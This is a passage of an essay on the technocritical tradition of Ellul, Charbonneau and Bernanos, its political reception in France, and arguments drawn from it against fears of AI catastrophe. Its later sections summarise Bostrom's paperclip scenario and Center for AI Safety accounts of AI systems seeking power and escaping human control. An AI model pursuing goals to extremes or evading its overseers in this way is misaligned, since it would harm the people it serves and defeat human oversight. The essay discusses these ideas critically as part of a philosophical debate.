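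The Algerian war damaged Ellul's standing on the left more than any of this. Some French opponents of the war carried money for the National Liberation Front (FLN), which was fighting for independence, and many others expected critics of the FLN to keep quiet. Ellul refused to give the FLN unconditional support. He also detested the OAS, the secret army of French settlers and officers who used terrorism to keep Algeria French, and he warned both camps about their violence and propaganda. His critics had a fair point that backing neither side in a colonial war does little to end colonial rule, but his refusal to take sides does not show that he wanted that rule to continue.

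Ellul's late writing on Islam is harder to reconcile with the label "critical left", and his stand on Algeria does not explain it. In *La Subversion du christianisme* (1984) he partly blamed Islam for the idea of holy war among Christians. He then wrote forewords for Bat Ye'or, who presents the history of Christians and Jews under Muslim rule as continuous subjection, and in one he called jihad an institution of Muslim society rather than an event. In *Islam et judéo-christianisme*, published posthumously in 2004, he denies that Abraham, monotheism and a sacred book give Judaism, Christianity and Islam much in common. Bat Ye'or later popularised the term "Eurabia" for a supposed plan by European leaders to submit the continent to the Arab world, and the far right adopted the term.

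Ellul is responsible for his forewords, though not for that theory, which she published after his death. He insisted that Christians had turned a religion of love into a caricature of itself, and that critics should distinguish the faith from what its institutions had done. He seems not to have allowed Muslims the same distinction. This is a serious fault in his judgment, and Chastenet's account of him is incomplete without it. It does not affect his account of technique, whose six characteristics do not depend on his view of Islam. Nor does it make him nostalgic for Christendom, since his 1984 book attacks what Christendom had become.

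### What later readers add and leave out

Conservatives have nonetheless found Ellul and Charbonneau congenial. The main French outlet for this interest was *Limite*, a review that young Catholics launched in September 2015, a few months after Pope Francis published his environmental encyclical, *Laudato si'*. Several founders had met at the 2013 protests against same-sex marriage. Flipo (2019), in *Limite*, describes a print run of a few thousand copies and a far larger reputation. The review often cited Ellul and Charbonneau to support a third way between capitalism and state socialism, and gave a special issue almost the same title as a collection of their early essays, *Nous sommes des révolutionnaires malgré nous* ("We are revolutionaries in spite of ourselves").

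The conservatives' use of the essays is evidence about Ellul and Charbonneau's argument if the conservatives could reach their own conclusions from that argument alone, but it is mostly evidence about the conservatives if they had to add premises or leave some out.

Three of the founders had published a short book, *Nos Limites* (2014), in which they support farmers' cooperatives and the occupation of the planned airport site at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, and quote Marx and Gramsci. But Flipo finds that the book's unifying theme is a need for roots in family, religion and nation, pictured as concentric circles. The three doubt that people can emancipate themselves, and expect most attempts to end in desolation. Flipo says they keep only Charbonneau's assumption that a couple consists of a man and a woman, which hardly anybody questioned when he was writing. They do not mention that Ellul, despite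 his religious opinions, supported assisted reproduction and defended a medical centre that provided abortions.

The founders therefore had to drop much of Ellul's thought and add the nation to it. Charbonneau is an even odder choice, because he wanted heirs to be free to leave. Their use of the two men shows that criticism of technology can be combined with conservative politics, but not that it leads to such politics.

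Flipo classes *Limite* as conservative, not reactionary or far right, because its writers accepted democracy and parts of modern life. He interviewed several of them. The editor, Paul Piccarreta, said he felt he belonged to the left and wanted to take ecology to conservatives, and another member of the board was a Muslim with socialist views. But one issue defended the policies of Viktor Orbán, and some founders moved on to *L'Incorrect*, a far-right magazine. Flipo also objects to *amalgame*, treating two political ideas as identical because they share a few features. He accuses François, the historian of far-right ecology, of confusing the refusal of industrial progress with the refusal of all emancipation. But he tells the writers of *Limite* that they must answer for what they publish, not just protest against *amalgame*.

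The history of the Nouvelle Droite is further evidence that criticism of technology does not lead directly to the right. François reports in La Vie des idées (2021) that de Benoist took up antitechnological themes only about twenty years after dismissing ecology, once his circle had absorbed Heidegger's philosophy of rootedness. If such criticism naturally belonged to antimodern politics, one would expect the antimodern right to have adopted it sooner.

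The historian François Jarrige, whose *Technocritiques* was reviewed in La Vie des idées (2016), finds criticism of machines among very diverse authors and groups, in Europe and outside it, for as long as there has been industry. He also argues that no innovation was inevitable, since each met conflicts whose outcome was uncertain at the time. Ferry's argument would require these critics to have shared something beyond their objections, and Jarrige's evidence suggests they did not.

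### The quarrel over the anti-industrial current

In Ferry's day liberals made the charge against ecologists, but now activists on the left make it against one another. Most of its targets belong to the anti-industrial current, a radical milieu that formed in the 1980s and 1990s around the review and publishing house Encyclopédie des Nuisances. The best-known group is Pièces et main d'œuvre, which started in Grenoble with campaigns against nanotechnology and biometric identity cards. Its website carries Bernard-Maugiron's portrait of Charbonneau and Ellul, which honours them as precursors.

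The philosopher Stéphanie Roza included Pièces et main d'œuvre in *La gauche contre les Lumières ?* ("The left against the Enlightenment?", 2020). In a passage the group quotes in *Le doigt, la lune et les imbéciles*, she describes a refusal to hope for any progress, even political or social. The group answers that she is lying or pretending to work, because it has always distinguished technical progress from the other kinds. The distinction is fair, and Ellul made it too. A wider quarrel followed the sociologist Antoine Dubiau's *Écofascismes* (2022). In Ricochets' *Qui a peur de la critique anti-industrielle ?*, Collectif Ruptures defends the anti-industrial current against the words "reactionary" and "proto-fascist", and says its members need these ideas to understand how smartphones have extended the culture industry into every moment of the day.

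The accusers also complained, more specifically, that anti-industrial groups neglect or despise feminism, antiracism and the rights of gay and trans people. In 2014 Pièces et main d'œuvre serialised a book against artificial reproduction, and the argument over it never really ended. In 2025 a working group of Extinction Rebellion in France wrote notes making the same complaint about Anti-Tech Résistance, an organisation that appeared in 2022. A critic could establish this charge from what the groups say and do without showing anything about criticism of technology in general. In Terrestres' *Casser leurs machines* (2025), the organisers of a yearly festival observe that people often present feminism and technocritique as adversaries, but they identify with both. They refuse smartphones, resist nuclear power and read Donna Haraway, which suggests that the two positions are compatible.

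### The Lille statement

In the title of a statement published on 16 December 2025, six groups in Lille asked whether Anti-Tech Résistance is half fascist and half reactionary. The groups were L'Offensive, which was preparing for the city elections; Onestlatech, a collective of technology workers; the local branches of Les Soulèvements de la Terre and Extinction Rebellion; and two antifascist groups. They say that Anti-Tech Résistance takes its ideas from Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995, and its heritage from Pièces et main d'œuvre, which they call antiqueer, Islamophobic and sexist. They accuse the organisation of ignoring every form of domination except technology, and of offering only a "reactionary return" to tools from before the industrial revolution. They say that ecology's repressed fascism is taking shape, "so no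 pity", and that the organisation's members are not comrades and are not welcome at their events.

The reply, Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Lille : l'« Offensive » des techies néo-bolcheviques*, is by a local writer who calls the group his friends. He traces the antifascists' idea of a repressed fascism to the 1992 book by Ferry, a philosopher who later served as a minister under Jacques Chirac. He also compares the signatories to Georges Marchais, the Communist leader who in the 1970s accused the first ecologists of reviving a reactionary theory of population. But the origin of the idea does not refute it, and neither does the writer's long account of how one founder of L'Offensive runs a software cooperative whose product EDF, KPMG and the government use. A software developer may well have an interest in defending automation, but his arguments still need an answer.

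He answers that fascist Italy, Germany and Japan relied on advanced science and industry, and that Vichy's ambitions were just as industrial. He also rejects the choice between going forward and going back, and adds that nobody can return to a world before industry, since people will have to live with its permanent waste. This is a good reply to the label "reactionary", because wanting older tools is different from wanting an older social order. Someone could want hand looms, equal pay and elected village councils. The Low-tech Lab's directory lists Anti-Tech Résistance's activities as courses, talks, film debates and outings to learn peasant skills, which do not seem much like fascist politics.

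He also uses Charbonneau to turn the accusation around. In *Le Feu vert*, Charbonneau wrote that "ecofascism has the future on its side", meaning that shortages would force governments of the left or the right to manage nature with more and more regulations, fines and prisons. Dubiau objects that this has nothing to do with historical fascism. He has a point, since a bureaucracy that fines people for picking flowers does not mobilize the nation for war or have a party militia. The writer answers that Ellul hid Jews during the war and must have understood fascism. Hiding Jews showed Ellul's courage, but it does not settle what Charbonneau meant by "ecofascism" in 1980.

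Other parts of the reply are wrong. Its author says that Mussolini's Italy never repressed homosexuality, to show that fascism is not essentially about persecuting minorities. But in 1939 the police in Catania sent dozens of gay men into exile on an island. He also claims that no ecologist has ever proposed forced sterilisation, a few lines after praising *The Population Bomb* (1968). In that book, Paul Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to sterilise all men with three or more children.

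The writer also responds weakly to the complaint about neglecting other struggles. He says that accusations without evidence do not deserve refutation, and he is entitled to ask for quotations. But he then mocks inclusive spelling and tells readers that ecology does not care about anyone's "identity". An undecided trans reader would probably finish the text agreeing with the signatories.

On disability, he argues mainly about vocabulary. The signatories accuse the movement of ableism and eugenics. He replies that Pièces et main d'œuvre has campaigned against genetic selection for years, which is true and makes "eugenics" a poor choice of word. He adds that if ecologists did refuse medical care to the sick, the proper term would be social Darwinism. But people with diabetes depend on insulin from industrial fermenters, and anyone who wants to dismantle the whole industrial system owes them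 an explanation of who would make it afterwards, however progressive his other opinions are.

Kaczynski's use of Ellul does reveal something about Ellul's argument. Kaczynski had read and admired *The Technological Society* years before his first bomb. The reply calls the murders stupid and repugnant but thinks highly of the manifesto, and it quotes a communiqué in which Kaczynski says that the enemy is neither capitalism nor socialism but the industrial and technological system itself. He did not have to distort Ellul to get this far. If all techniques form one whole, and every reform strengthens it, then a reader can only submit to the system or try to destroy it. Ellul's Christian belief in renouncing power gave him another option, but he kept that for his theological books. Someone who accepts the strict version of technique's autonomy without the faith loses that reason for restraint.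 This does not excuse posting bombs, and a murderer's approval does not make the thesis false, but it is a reason to be careful with the strict version. The weaker version, in which some remedies work, does not leave submission and destruction as the only choices.

The underlying disagreement is about whether machines are neutral. The signatories think that complexity and the division of labour are not undemocratic in themselves, and they blame owners for directing machines for profit. They want to seize the tools, plan their use democratically and automate in order to work less. Ellul and Charbonneau hoped for something similar in 1935, but Ellul later stopped believing that a change of owner would be enough. The reply takes the same view, quoting Lenin's remark that socialism needs the technique of large-scale capitalism and a state that holds tens of millions of people to one norm. That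 remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that new owners would run the factory very differently.

### Régnauld's criticism from inside

Pièces et main d'œuvre has lately begun to use "reactionary" against the other side. In *Rejoignez-nous sur BAO !*, written after Donald Trump's re-election, the group points to the Silicon Valley owners who helped him and asks who the real reactionaries are. Irénée Régnauld, an essayist on technology, starts from the same alliance in *La sommation technologique* ("The technological summons"; La Fabrique, 2026). He sees it as a return of what the historian Jeffrey Herf called reactionary modernism, the combination of hatred for the Enlightenment with a cult of technology that Herf found among German nationalists before Hitler. Régnauld thinks digital technology fits easily with projects of conservative restoration, which is another difficulty for Ferry's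 package of technology, democracy and rights.

Régnauld nevertheless devotes a chapter to criticising his own camp. He writes that he does not want to disqualify other critics of technology, but that some of their positions are open to appropriation by the right, or to nostalgias that undermine the emancipation they hope for. He means those whose unstated goal is a break with industrial modernity, and those who respond to AI by asking only for a halt, without challenging capitalism. This charge is more careful than the one from Lille, because it concerns a weakness that opponents could exploit and does not depend on anyone being a secret fascist.

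Régnauld also rejects the "accelerationist" manifesto of Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, which urged the left to take over capitalist technology and push it further. He argues that capitalists built this technology for profit and for control over workers, so a new owner would have to transform it. He adds that the programme had no popular base and that the far right has since taken over the word "accelerationism". He proposes democratic control over the design of technology, in which citizens, unions and public services would decide which systems to shrink and what the remaining ones are for. People would also have a right not to digitise some activities at all.

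Ellul would have objected that the committees would need experts, and that the experts would end up deciding. Régnauld gives an example that could worry him. In January 2026 the city government of Bordeaux, where Ellul and Charbonneau had run their personalist group ninety years earlier, was backing an enormous data centre. The mayor was an ecologist, and the reason given in the headline of the report Régnauld cites was "it's the world we live in".

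## How the tradition is used to set aside fears of AI catastrophe

Régnauld faults activists who respond to AI by asking only for a halt. Many people want a halt because they fear an AI catastrophe, and some readers of Bernanos and Ellul object to that fear itself. These readers argue that the real danger is what machines turn people into, that technology escaped human control long ago, or that the thinking machine is a myth.

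Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, describes the fear of AI catastrophe fairly before criticising it. He traces it to 1949, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines able to learn might one day defy the people who built them. In the best-known modern version, *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so a machine far more intelligent than people would have a similar advantage over them. Bostrom thinks such a machine is possible because evolution has already produced general intelligence once, and because computers already calculate and communicate faster than brains do. The machine would not have to hate anyone to be dangerous. If its builders told it to make paperclips and it was capable enough, it might turn the whole planet into a paperclip factory,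 because they had not told it to spare the inhabitants.

The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a longer list of dangers in June 2023. Its researchers describe how a system might pursue a badly chosen goal to extremes, change its goals as its surroundings change, or seek power because power helps with almost any goal. They also cover people using AI to do harm on purpose.

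### Robotised humans instead of robots

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI issued by two departments of the Holy See and approved by Pope Francis, quotes Bernanos's sentence about people who learn from childhood to want only what machines can give. It calls this challenge as true today as it was when Bernanos wrote. It also warns of a "digital reductionism" in which people set aside whatever a computer cannot handle and eventually forget it.

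The Vatican's note does not pair this quotation with a dismissal of catastrophe. In an earlier passage, on weapons, the Vatican's officials mention researchers who fear that AI could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. They say that this danger "demands serious attention", and then that the misuse of AI by malicious people is more immediate. They therefore rank the danger below misuse, but they never say that the robotisation of humans matters more. They also approach it through autonomous weapons, whereas the danger from Bostrom's paperclip factory does not depend on an army. Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, takes the note to be tempering both hopes and fears about human-level AI. This fits the passage on weapons less well than the one on artificial general intelligence, where the officials worry mainly that people will make an idol of it.

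The argument that does set aside fears of catastrophe appeared in the Catholic daily *La Croix* on 14 May 2024. In *Intelligence artificielle*, Besnier, Besse and Duquesne, a philosopher, a mathematician and a journalist, express alarm at the money that has poured into AI since ChatGPT.

1. People who deal with machines all day come to resemble them. They simplify their language, for example, so that the machine can understand it.
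2. This is already happening in shops, public services and private life.
3. Debates about machines taking control have lost touch with reality.
4. Those debates distract the public from less visible dangers.
5. So people should fear becoming machines rather than being overtaken by them.

The conclusion is very close to Bernanos, but the article doesn't mention him, Ellul or Charbonneau. Besnier had already made the first point in *L'Homme simplifié* ("Simplified man", 2012), a book about people who learn to press the star key when a telephone menu tells them to. He may have been thinking of Bernanos, or only of his own experience with such menus.

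The three are inconsistent about whether they deny the risk. At one point they say only that a takeover is not among the first consequences of AI, which ranks the risk without denying it. At the end they want the myths of science fiction to stay in the cinema, which sounds like a denial. The closest they come to giving a reason for the denial is their claim that AI has nothing in common with human intelligence.

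Their evidence that people are changing is weaker than they suggest. They say that the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, is more developed in London taxi drivers who use a map than in those who use satellite navigation, which they say makes it shrink over time. None of the three studies they cite made this comparison. In one, people who walked unfamiliar streets with a GPS device learned the layout less well than people who had been shown the route. In another, volunteers in a brain scanner navigated through a film of Soho, and the hippocampus responded to new streets when they chose the route themselves but not when they followed instructions. These results suggest that people stop practising a skill once a machine does it for them, but they do not show that anyone's brain has shrunk.

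People worried about catastrophe would support the article's practical request, which is that somebody weigh the benefits and risks of an AI system before its release. Besnier and colleagues complain that the European Union's AI Act seldom requires this.

A blunter version is *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle*, which the Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre published. The main text is by a physicist who teaches at a lycée. He expects people to give up deciding for themselves, freely and gladly, rather than a coup by computers or an "apocalyptic singularity" that wipes people from the earth. His pupils already hand in homework written by a program, and hikers already follow whatever route their phone has calculated. He thinks the idea of independence will eventually vanish, so that people will not even understand that there was something to defend.

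The physicist also says that those who warn of extermination exaggerate or invent the danger so that everything else about AI looks harmless or desirable by comparison. He calls this an old technique of manipulation by fear. He regards petitions for a moratorium as a diversion, and asks which of AI's problems a delay of one, five or ten years would solve.

He rules out an AI takeover outright and gives no argument. He declines to discuss how good the programs will be in five, ten or twenty years, because a technical debate leaves the public out and hands the question to experts. That is a decent reason for talking about politics first, but whether a takeover is possible depends on how good the programs become.

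In these passages he draws on his classroom and on the tobacco and drug companies that hid the harm they did, rather than on Ellul. He contradicts Ellul's strict thesis in one respect by insisting that no law of nature or direction of history makes AI inevitable. He thinks the belief in unstoppable progress is a modern version of the old belief in a divine order, and that it is convenient for anyone who wants to stifle opposition.

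The philosopher Éric Sadin is more open about his debt to Ellul. He named his 2018 book on AI, *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle*, after Ellul's *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle*. His main complaint is that people increasingly rely on computer systems to determine what is true and what to do about it. He fears that humans will become robotised, and a person could share that fear whatever they thought about human extinction.

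### Technology that is already out of control

Heystee, a Canadian, depends on Ellul from beginning to end. He works through the six characteristics of technique and finds examples of each in AI. Engineers developed image recognition and language processing, he says, because earlier techniques had produced more data than people could sort. Software engineers need mines for their metals, and mining companies will need software to run automated machinery at the rock face, so neither industry will be able to do without the other. From this account of technique he argues:

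1. A technology is out of control if it runs counter to human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to bring it back under them.
2. In a technological society, the search for efficiency determines which methods people use and, in the end, which goals they pursue.
3. There is no obvious way to change this, because people can solve the problems that technique causes only by using more technique.
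4. So technology is already out of control.
5. Warnings about a future rogue AI imply that people still control their machines.
6. So these warnings risk hiding the present situation, which people should treat as urgent.

Heystee avoids the word "rogue" for the present situation because people willingly advance technique, whereas the victims of a rogue machine would know that it was an enemy thwarting them. Accountants, doctors and factory workers learn to do their jobs as efficiently as possible, and most of them believe that efficiency gets them more of what they want. People who choose an inefficient life end up at the margins, where they do not hinder technique.

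He therefore thinks Bostrom looks for the danger in the wrong place. Bostrom discusses ways to confine a superintelligence, such as physically isolating it, but these make sense only if there is a particular machine to confine. The drive to efficiency cannot be switched off, because it is part of how schools, offices and hospitals work.

Heystee also questions Bostrom's hope that programmers could give AI human values. That hope assumes that people have chosen their present values freely and that a society built on them is more or less desirable. If Ellul is right, people hold the values that technique encourages. It seems to follow that even a machine that learned those values perfectly would only continue in the same direction. This is a serious question for anyone trying to build such a machine, even if the machine is not dangerous.

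Heystee expects calls to pause AI research to be ignored. He cites nuclear energy as a precedent, repeating Ellul's claim that it could not have developed without the bomb, though the Canadian reactors are evidence against this. He also finds some support for Ellul on the other side of the argument, among researchers at the Center for AI Safety. They expect competitors to choose whatever works best at the expense of safety, which is roughly what Ellul meant by automatism.

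Heystee does not deny the risk of catastrophe. He says that Bostrom and the Center seem to make reasonable cases, defers to their expertise on how likely a rogue superintelligence is, and is happy to take their word about the paperclip machine. It isn't clear that he even ranks the danger lower. He complains that thinking about it may lead people to believe that everything is under control in the meantime.

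But he also says that people's ability to limit or direct technical developments will be "marginal at best" as long as they live in a technological society. A reader who accepts both statements should conclude that the catastrophe may well come and that hardly anyone can do anything about it, a bleaker view than Bostrom's. In a footnote, however, Heystee allows that if enough individuals made a stand, they could change the direction of society in unforeseeable ways.

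He defines "out of control" technology as technology that runs counter to human purposes, but much of what he goes on to say shows only that it is not subordinate to them. A river is not subordinate to the farmers beside it, and in most years it does them no harm. He was also writing in 2023, when he could still say that no particular machine had defied people in a significant way.

### The thinking machine as a myth

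Azaïs's essay *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, first published in the French online magazine *Lundi matin*, starts from two public appeals of 2023. In March, a group that included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. They also asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace them. Azaïs describes this appeal as a moratorium on AI research, which is broader than the pause its signatories requested. At the end of May, AI researchers and engineers launched a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

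He notices something odd about these appeals. Inventors have always told stories about their machines in order to sell them, but the stories used to be flattering. Here the people who develop a technology were saying that it might wipe out humanity. He connects this with the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will one day set off technical progress that people can no longer control. He argues:

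1. Computer systems already organise much of social life as though human intelligence were a kind of calculation, and people adapt themselves to these systems.
2. A truly autonomous thinking machine exists only in the imagination.
3. The story of such a machine takes the independence that the technological system already has and moves it into the future, giving it a supernatural form that people cannot influence.
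4. People who are absorbed in the story do not see the system they live in, or do not think of criticising it.
5. So people should read the singularity as "an allegory of our own present", and not as a forecast.

On this view, fear of a future AI catastrophe can distract people from the harm technology is already doing, much as villagers might guard their well every night against a monster and still drink the water that is making them ill.

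For the first premise, Azaïs gives the example of trading programs, which he says produce the market's future more than they predict it. He also borrows the phrase "algorithmic governmentality" from the Belgian legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy, who uses it to mean governing people by gathering data on their behaviour and acting on what they are likely to do next, without asking them for reasons or giving them any. Azaïs thinks AI exercises power this way, and does so most effectively when nobody notices.

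Azaïs finds two passages in Ellul that fit his case very well. In *The Technological System*, Ellul says that technique became autonomous through growth that no one planned, and that people should look for its autonomy there and not in an "uprising of the robots". Ellul also explains how frightening science fiction can reassure its audience. Real technology looks nothing like the monstrous inventions in the stories, so people find it perfectly acceptable and take refuge in it from the fiction.

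The physicist in Grenoble has much the same idea, but thinks somebody arranges the contrast on purpose. Ellul explains it without a plot, and Azaïs mostly follows him. Azaïs accepts that the leading researchers raise these questions in earnest, and mentions that Geoffrey Hinton eventually left Google over them. He is less convincing when he puts Yann LeCun in the same group, since LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the fear of extinction in public. Azaïs adds that it hardly matters whether the fear is sincere, self-interested or secretly a hope, because in each case people treat technology as sacred. That may be so when explaining why the story has such a hold on people, but it does not help anyone decide whether the story is true.

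Among the writers who rely on Ellul, Azaïs comes closest to denying the risk. He calls the autonomous machine a figment of the imagination and the singularity a mirage. He argues partly from definition. A technique is an operation that someone carries out to get a result, so a machine that no longer served anyone's purposes would not be a technique. But such a machine could still be dangerous. Azaïs also distinguishes "strong" AI from lesser kinds partly by consciousness, and describes the singularity as the moment when AI attains a form of it. Bostrom, however, defines superintelligence by performance alone, and his paperclip machine would not need to be conscious.

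Azaïs's other reason is more substantial. Ellul thought that no technology, however autonomous, could develop outside a particular economic, political and intellectual setting, and that it would fail without the right conditions. Azaïs therefore expects all sorts of disturbances to jam the machinery sooner or later. This prediction could turn out to be right or wrong, though he does not say which disturbances he expects or when.

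Azaïs is also suspicious of "alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He sees a contradiction in building tools so powerful that their makers no longer understand them and then expecting rules to keep them in check. Some people who want a pause would say almost the same, but he disagrees with them about what the rules are for. In his view, alignment, moratoria and legislation all serve to make AI acceptable and fit it into ordinary life. He thinks people's only real choice is whether to go on treating technology as sacred, and on this point he leaves more room for human responsibility than he thinks Ellul does.

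### Readers who draw the opposite conclusion

Other admirers of the tradition see no conflict between its worries and the fear of catastrophe. Word on Fire's essay on Bernanos and Pope Leo XIV opens with a sentence by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The essay places Bernanos's remark about destroying matter directly after Good's sentence.

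The pairing is more apt than the essayist may have realised, because Bernanos feared that people would have the same docility that Good hoped for in machines.

The essayist adds that Bernanos saw an intoxication with technology that could lead to "our utter destruction". The supporting passages are well chosen. In one, Bernanos tells his contemporaries that even a hundred million dead would not cure them of wanting to go faster. But the essay does not explain how Good's machine might escape control, or why people who love speed would be likely to build it. It ends with AI as a challenge to the soul and to society, which is closer to the Vatican's concern than to Good's. The essayist is also careless with history, and has Bernanos coming home to "the hated Vichy France" in 1947, three years after the Vichy government fell. The essay is evidence that a Catholic reader can hold both fears, but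 it does little to connect them.

Anti-Tech Résistance, the target of the Lille statement, uses the fear of extinction as a reason to reject AI altogether. In *European Cyber Week*, a press release of 20 November 2024, its Rennes group announces that it forced the cancellation of a talk at a cybersecurity and defence conference. The group describes AI as a technology that eminent scientists consider the main existential threat to the human species and to life.

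They then give five reasons for opposing it, hardly any of which concern extinction. They object that France talks about sovereignty while allowing Microsoft to invest more than four billion euros, partly in data centres. They point to the energy and water that AI consumes when the public has to save energy. They ask what will happen when terrorists get hold of extremely powerful systems, and when the French state uses software like that used by the Israeli army in Gaza against its own citizens. They never describe a machine that escapes its makers. They seem to have adopted the scientists' alarm without their reasoning, and they do not rank the dangers.

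The release names none of the three writers. The connection with the tradition is mainly through Pièces et main d'œuvre. The alliance is awkward because the physicist calls talk of extinction an old trick for making the rest of AI look harmless. It has not had that effect on the activists in Rennes, who use it to argue that none of AI is acceptable.

### What the three writers said about the bomb

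None of the three writers lived to see a machine that could hold a conversation, but all of them lived to see the atomic bomb. Bernanos, however, wrote that the danger did not lie in the multiplication of machines before he knew that one machine could destroy a city. The Vatican's footnote traces the sentence to "La révolution de la liberté", an essay of 1944, and he finished *La France contre les robots* in January 1945.

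Bernanos soon changed what he said about the workers who had smashed the first looms. In the book he had called machine-breaking an absurd dream. In his 1946 Geneva lecture, "The European Spirit and the World of Machines", he mentions that Einstein and Joliot-Curie feared an experiment in destruction that would blow up the whole planet. If they might be right, he asks, was the instinct of the weavers of Lyon so wrong? He adds that the bomb can wipe out a city in seven-tenths of a second, and that nobody is close to inventing a machine that could replace the city in the same time.

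Bernanos blames greed for this, not science. He thinks that without speculators driving research, physicists would have discovered how to split plutonium much later, and the discovery would not have come during a moral collapse that made any madness possible. He considers the present world only one of many possible modern worlds. He agrees that nothing can stop the human mind from advancing, but says it need not always advance in the same direction. On this point he is much less fatalistic than Heystee.

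In the same lecture he predicts that history will record that machinery changed the planet less than it changed the planet's master, and adds, "if a thinking being remains to write history". He takes the end of humanity seriously enough to mention it, but only in passing.

Ellul used the bomb mainly to illustrate how technique develops. In *The Technological Society* he supports his principal law, that people necessarily use whatever technique makes available, with a remark by Jacques Soustelle, who had been the minister responsible for atomic energy. Soustelle said that since the French bomb was possible, it was necessary. Ellul calls this a master phrase for all technical evolution. He left nuclear war out of his forecast, but the phrase is not reassuring about weapons, or about a dangerous AI if somebody worked out how to build one.

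Charbonneau, who had responded to Hiroshima with "An deux mille", did not treat physical disaster as a distraction from the loss of freedom. He thought fear of disaster would be the main excuse for taking freedom away.

The group in Grenoble has kept up his interest in physical disaster. In *Pourrons-nous survivre à la technologie ?*, it published a French translation of von Neumann (1955), an article that the mathematician John von Neumann wrote for *Fortune* after helping to develop the atomic bomb. In the preface the group calls him one of humanity's worst enemies, and one of the people best able to answer the question in his title. The physicist's "singularity" also goes back to von Neumann, at least in part. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled him saying that technical progress seemed to be approaching a singularity, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.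 So the group takes von Neumann's worries about survival seriously when they concern nuclear weapons, while its physicist mocks an idea about machines that von Neumann helped to start.

Bernanos, like Charbonneau, worried about what governments would do to prevent a disaster. In a passage in New Oxford Review's *Are We Living in Georges Bernanos’s Utilitarian Nightmare?*, he imagines a substance that would put a whole city at the mercy of the first person to come along. He expects nine-tenths of the population would then be police, and a citizen could not cross the street without twice taking down his trousers to show an officer he was not hiding a milligram of it.

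In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considers a very similar case, in which anyone could make an atomic bomb at home from ordinary materials. He examines constant surveillance of everybody as one way a civilisation might survive such a discovery. Bostrom sees much the same danger to the city as Bernanos, but he thinks the policeman, whom Bernanos considers a second disaster, might be worth putting up with.

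## Whether the charges weaken the arguments about AI

Bernanos was a French royalist, and Bostrom co-founded an association of transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings through technology, yet they imagined much the same dangerous substance and much the same policeman. A writer's politics are therefore a poor guide to whether he has described a danger correctly. They would matter only if his argument relied on them as a premise, or relied on the nostalgia or fatalism that critics associate with them.

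Three arguments against the fear of AI catastrophe draw on this tradition or resemble it. Besnier and his co-authors make the robotisation argument, that people should fear becoming machines. Heystee makes the autonomy argument, that technology is already out of control. Azaïs makes the myth argument, that the thinking machine is only a story and that the story hides the system people live in.

### Which premise each charge would hit

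| Charge | Robotisation argument | Autonomy argument | Myth argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactionary | None | None | None |
| Romantic (including ruralism) | Machines have changed people for the worse | People used to control their techniques | AI gives a false copy of human intelligence |
| Unfalsifiable | None, if someone says which habits to measure | Nothing people do restores control | The story hides the system, whatever anyone says about it |
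| Fatalistic | None | Calls for a pause will fail | Rules and pauses only make AI acceptable |

None of the three arguments involves restoring a monarchy, a Church or a village. Besnier and his co-authors want the benefits and risks of an AI system weighed before its release, which any republican could support. Azaïs first published his essay in a radical left magazine. The countryside hardly comes up either. The closest example is the Grenoble physicist's hiker, who follows whatever route his phone has worked out, and the same point could be made with a taxi driver. Proof that Bernanos wanted a king would matter only to readers who relied on his account of what the French used to be like.

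### Where the charges do damage

Some readers may well be taking Bernanos's word that people are coming to resemble machines. Anyone who says this must have some idea of what people were like before. Bernanos took his from an old France that he contrasted with Anglo-Saxon technique. In a passage that Word on Fire quotes, he says that the world had known only tools, each an extension of a human limb, until cotton machines appeared in England around 1760. This is false. The Domesday survey of 1086 recorded more than five thousand mills in England, most of them driven by water, and a watermill is not an extension of a human limb. Readers who get their picture of undamaged people from this contrast have no good reason to trust that picture.

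Heystee's argument depends on a picture of the past even more than Besnier's does, because his claim that people have lost control implies that they once had it. Following Ellul, he describes older societies in which techniques were few and local and spread slowly, so that people could fit them to their idea of the good life. He says that people could then decide how to apply a technique and even what sort of life to lead. But a younger son in Béarn who worked unpaid on his brother's farm could decide neither. Heystee might answer that he means communities rather than individuals. But a community's purposes were largely those of its powerful members, and a plough could benefit the landlord more than the ploughman. If "human control" in the past meant control by some humans over the rest, it is not clear that such control has disappeared.

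The myth argument depends on Azaïs's view that researchers falsify human thought when they break it into tasks and translate it into computer language. *L’accélérationnisme expérimental et le réformisme technocritique*, a bilingual essay on the website of the artist Grégory Chatonsky, challenges the idea of an original that machines spoil. The essayist holds that techniques have always formed human faculties and that human beings carry a wound that comes before any suffering, so nobody can point to an intact humanity that existed before the damage. The essayist also thinks that technocritique always comes too late and achieves little. Years of argument about online privacy produced a window asking visitors to accept cookies, and the essayist expects the argument about AI to produce a label reading "Made in AI". The European Union's AI Act does require some labels of this kind, but it also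 bans several uses of AI.

The charge of unfalsifiability is most damaging to the autonomy argument. Suppose a town bans phones from its schools. The ban needs rules, locked pouches and a study of exam results, all of which are techniques. If the town does nothing, technique prevails unopposed. If one family gives up its phones for peace at dinner, it only joins the people at the margins. Apart from the mass refusal that Heystee mentions in a footnote, it is hard to think of anything the town could do that he would count as control.

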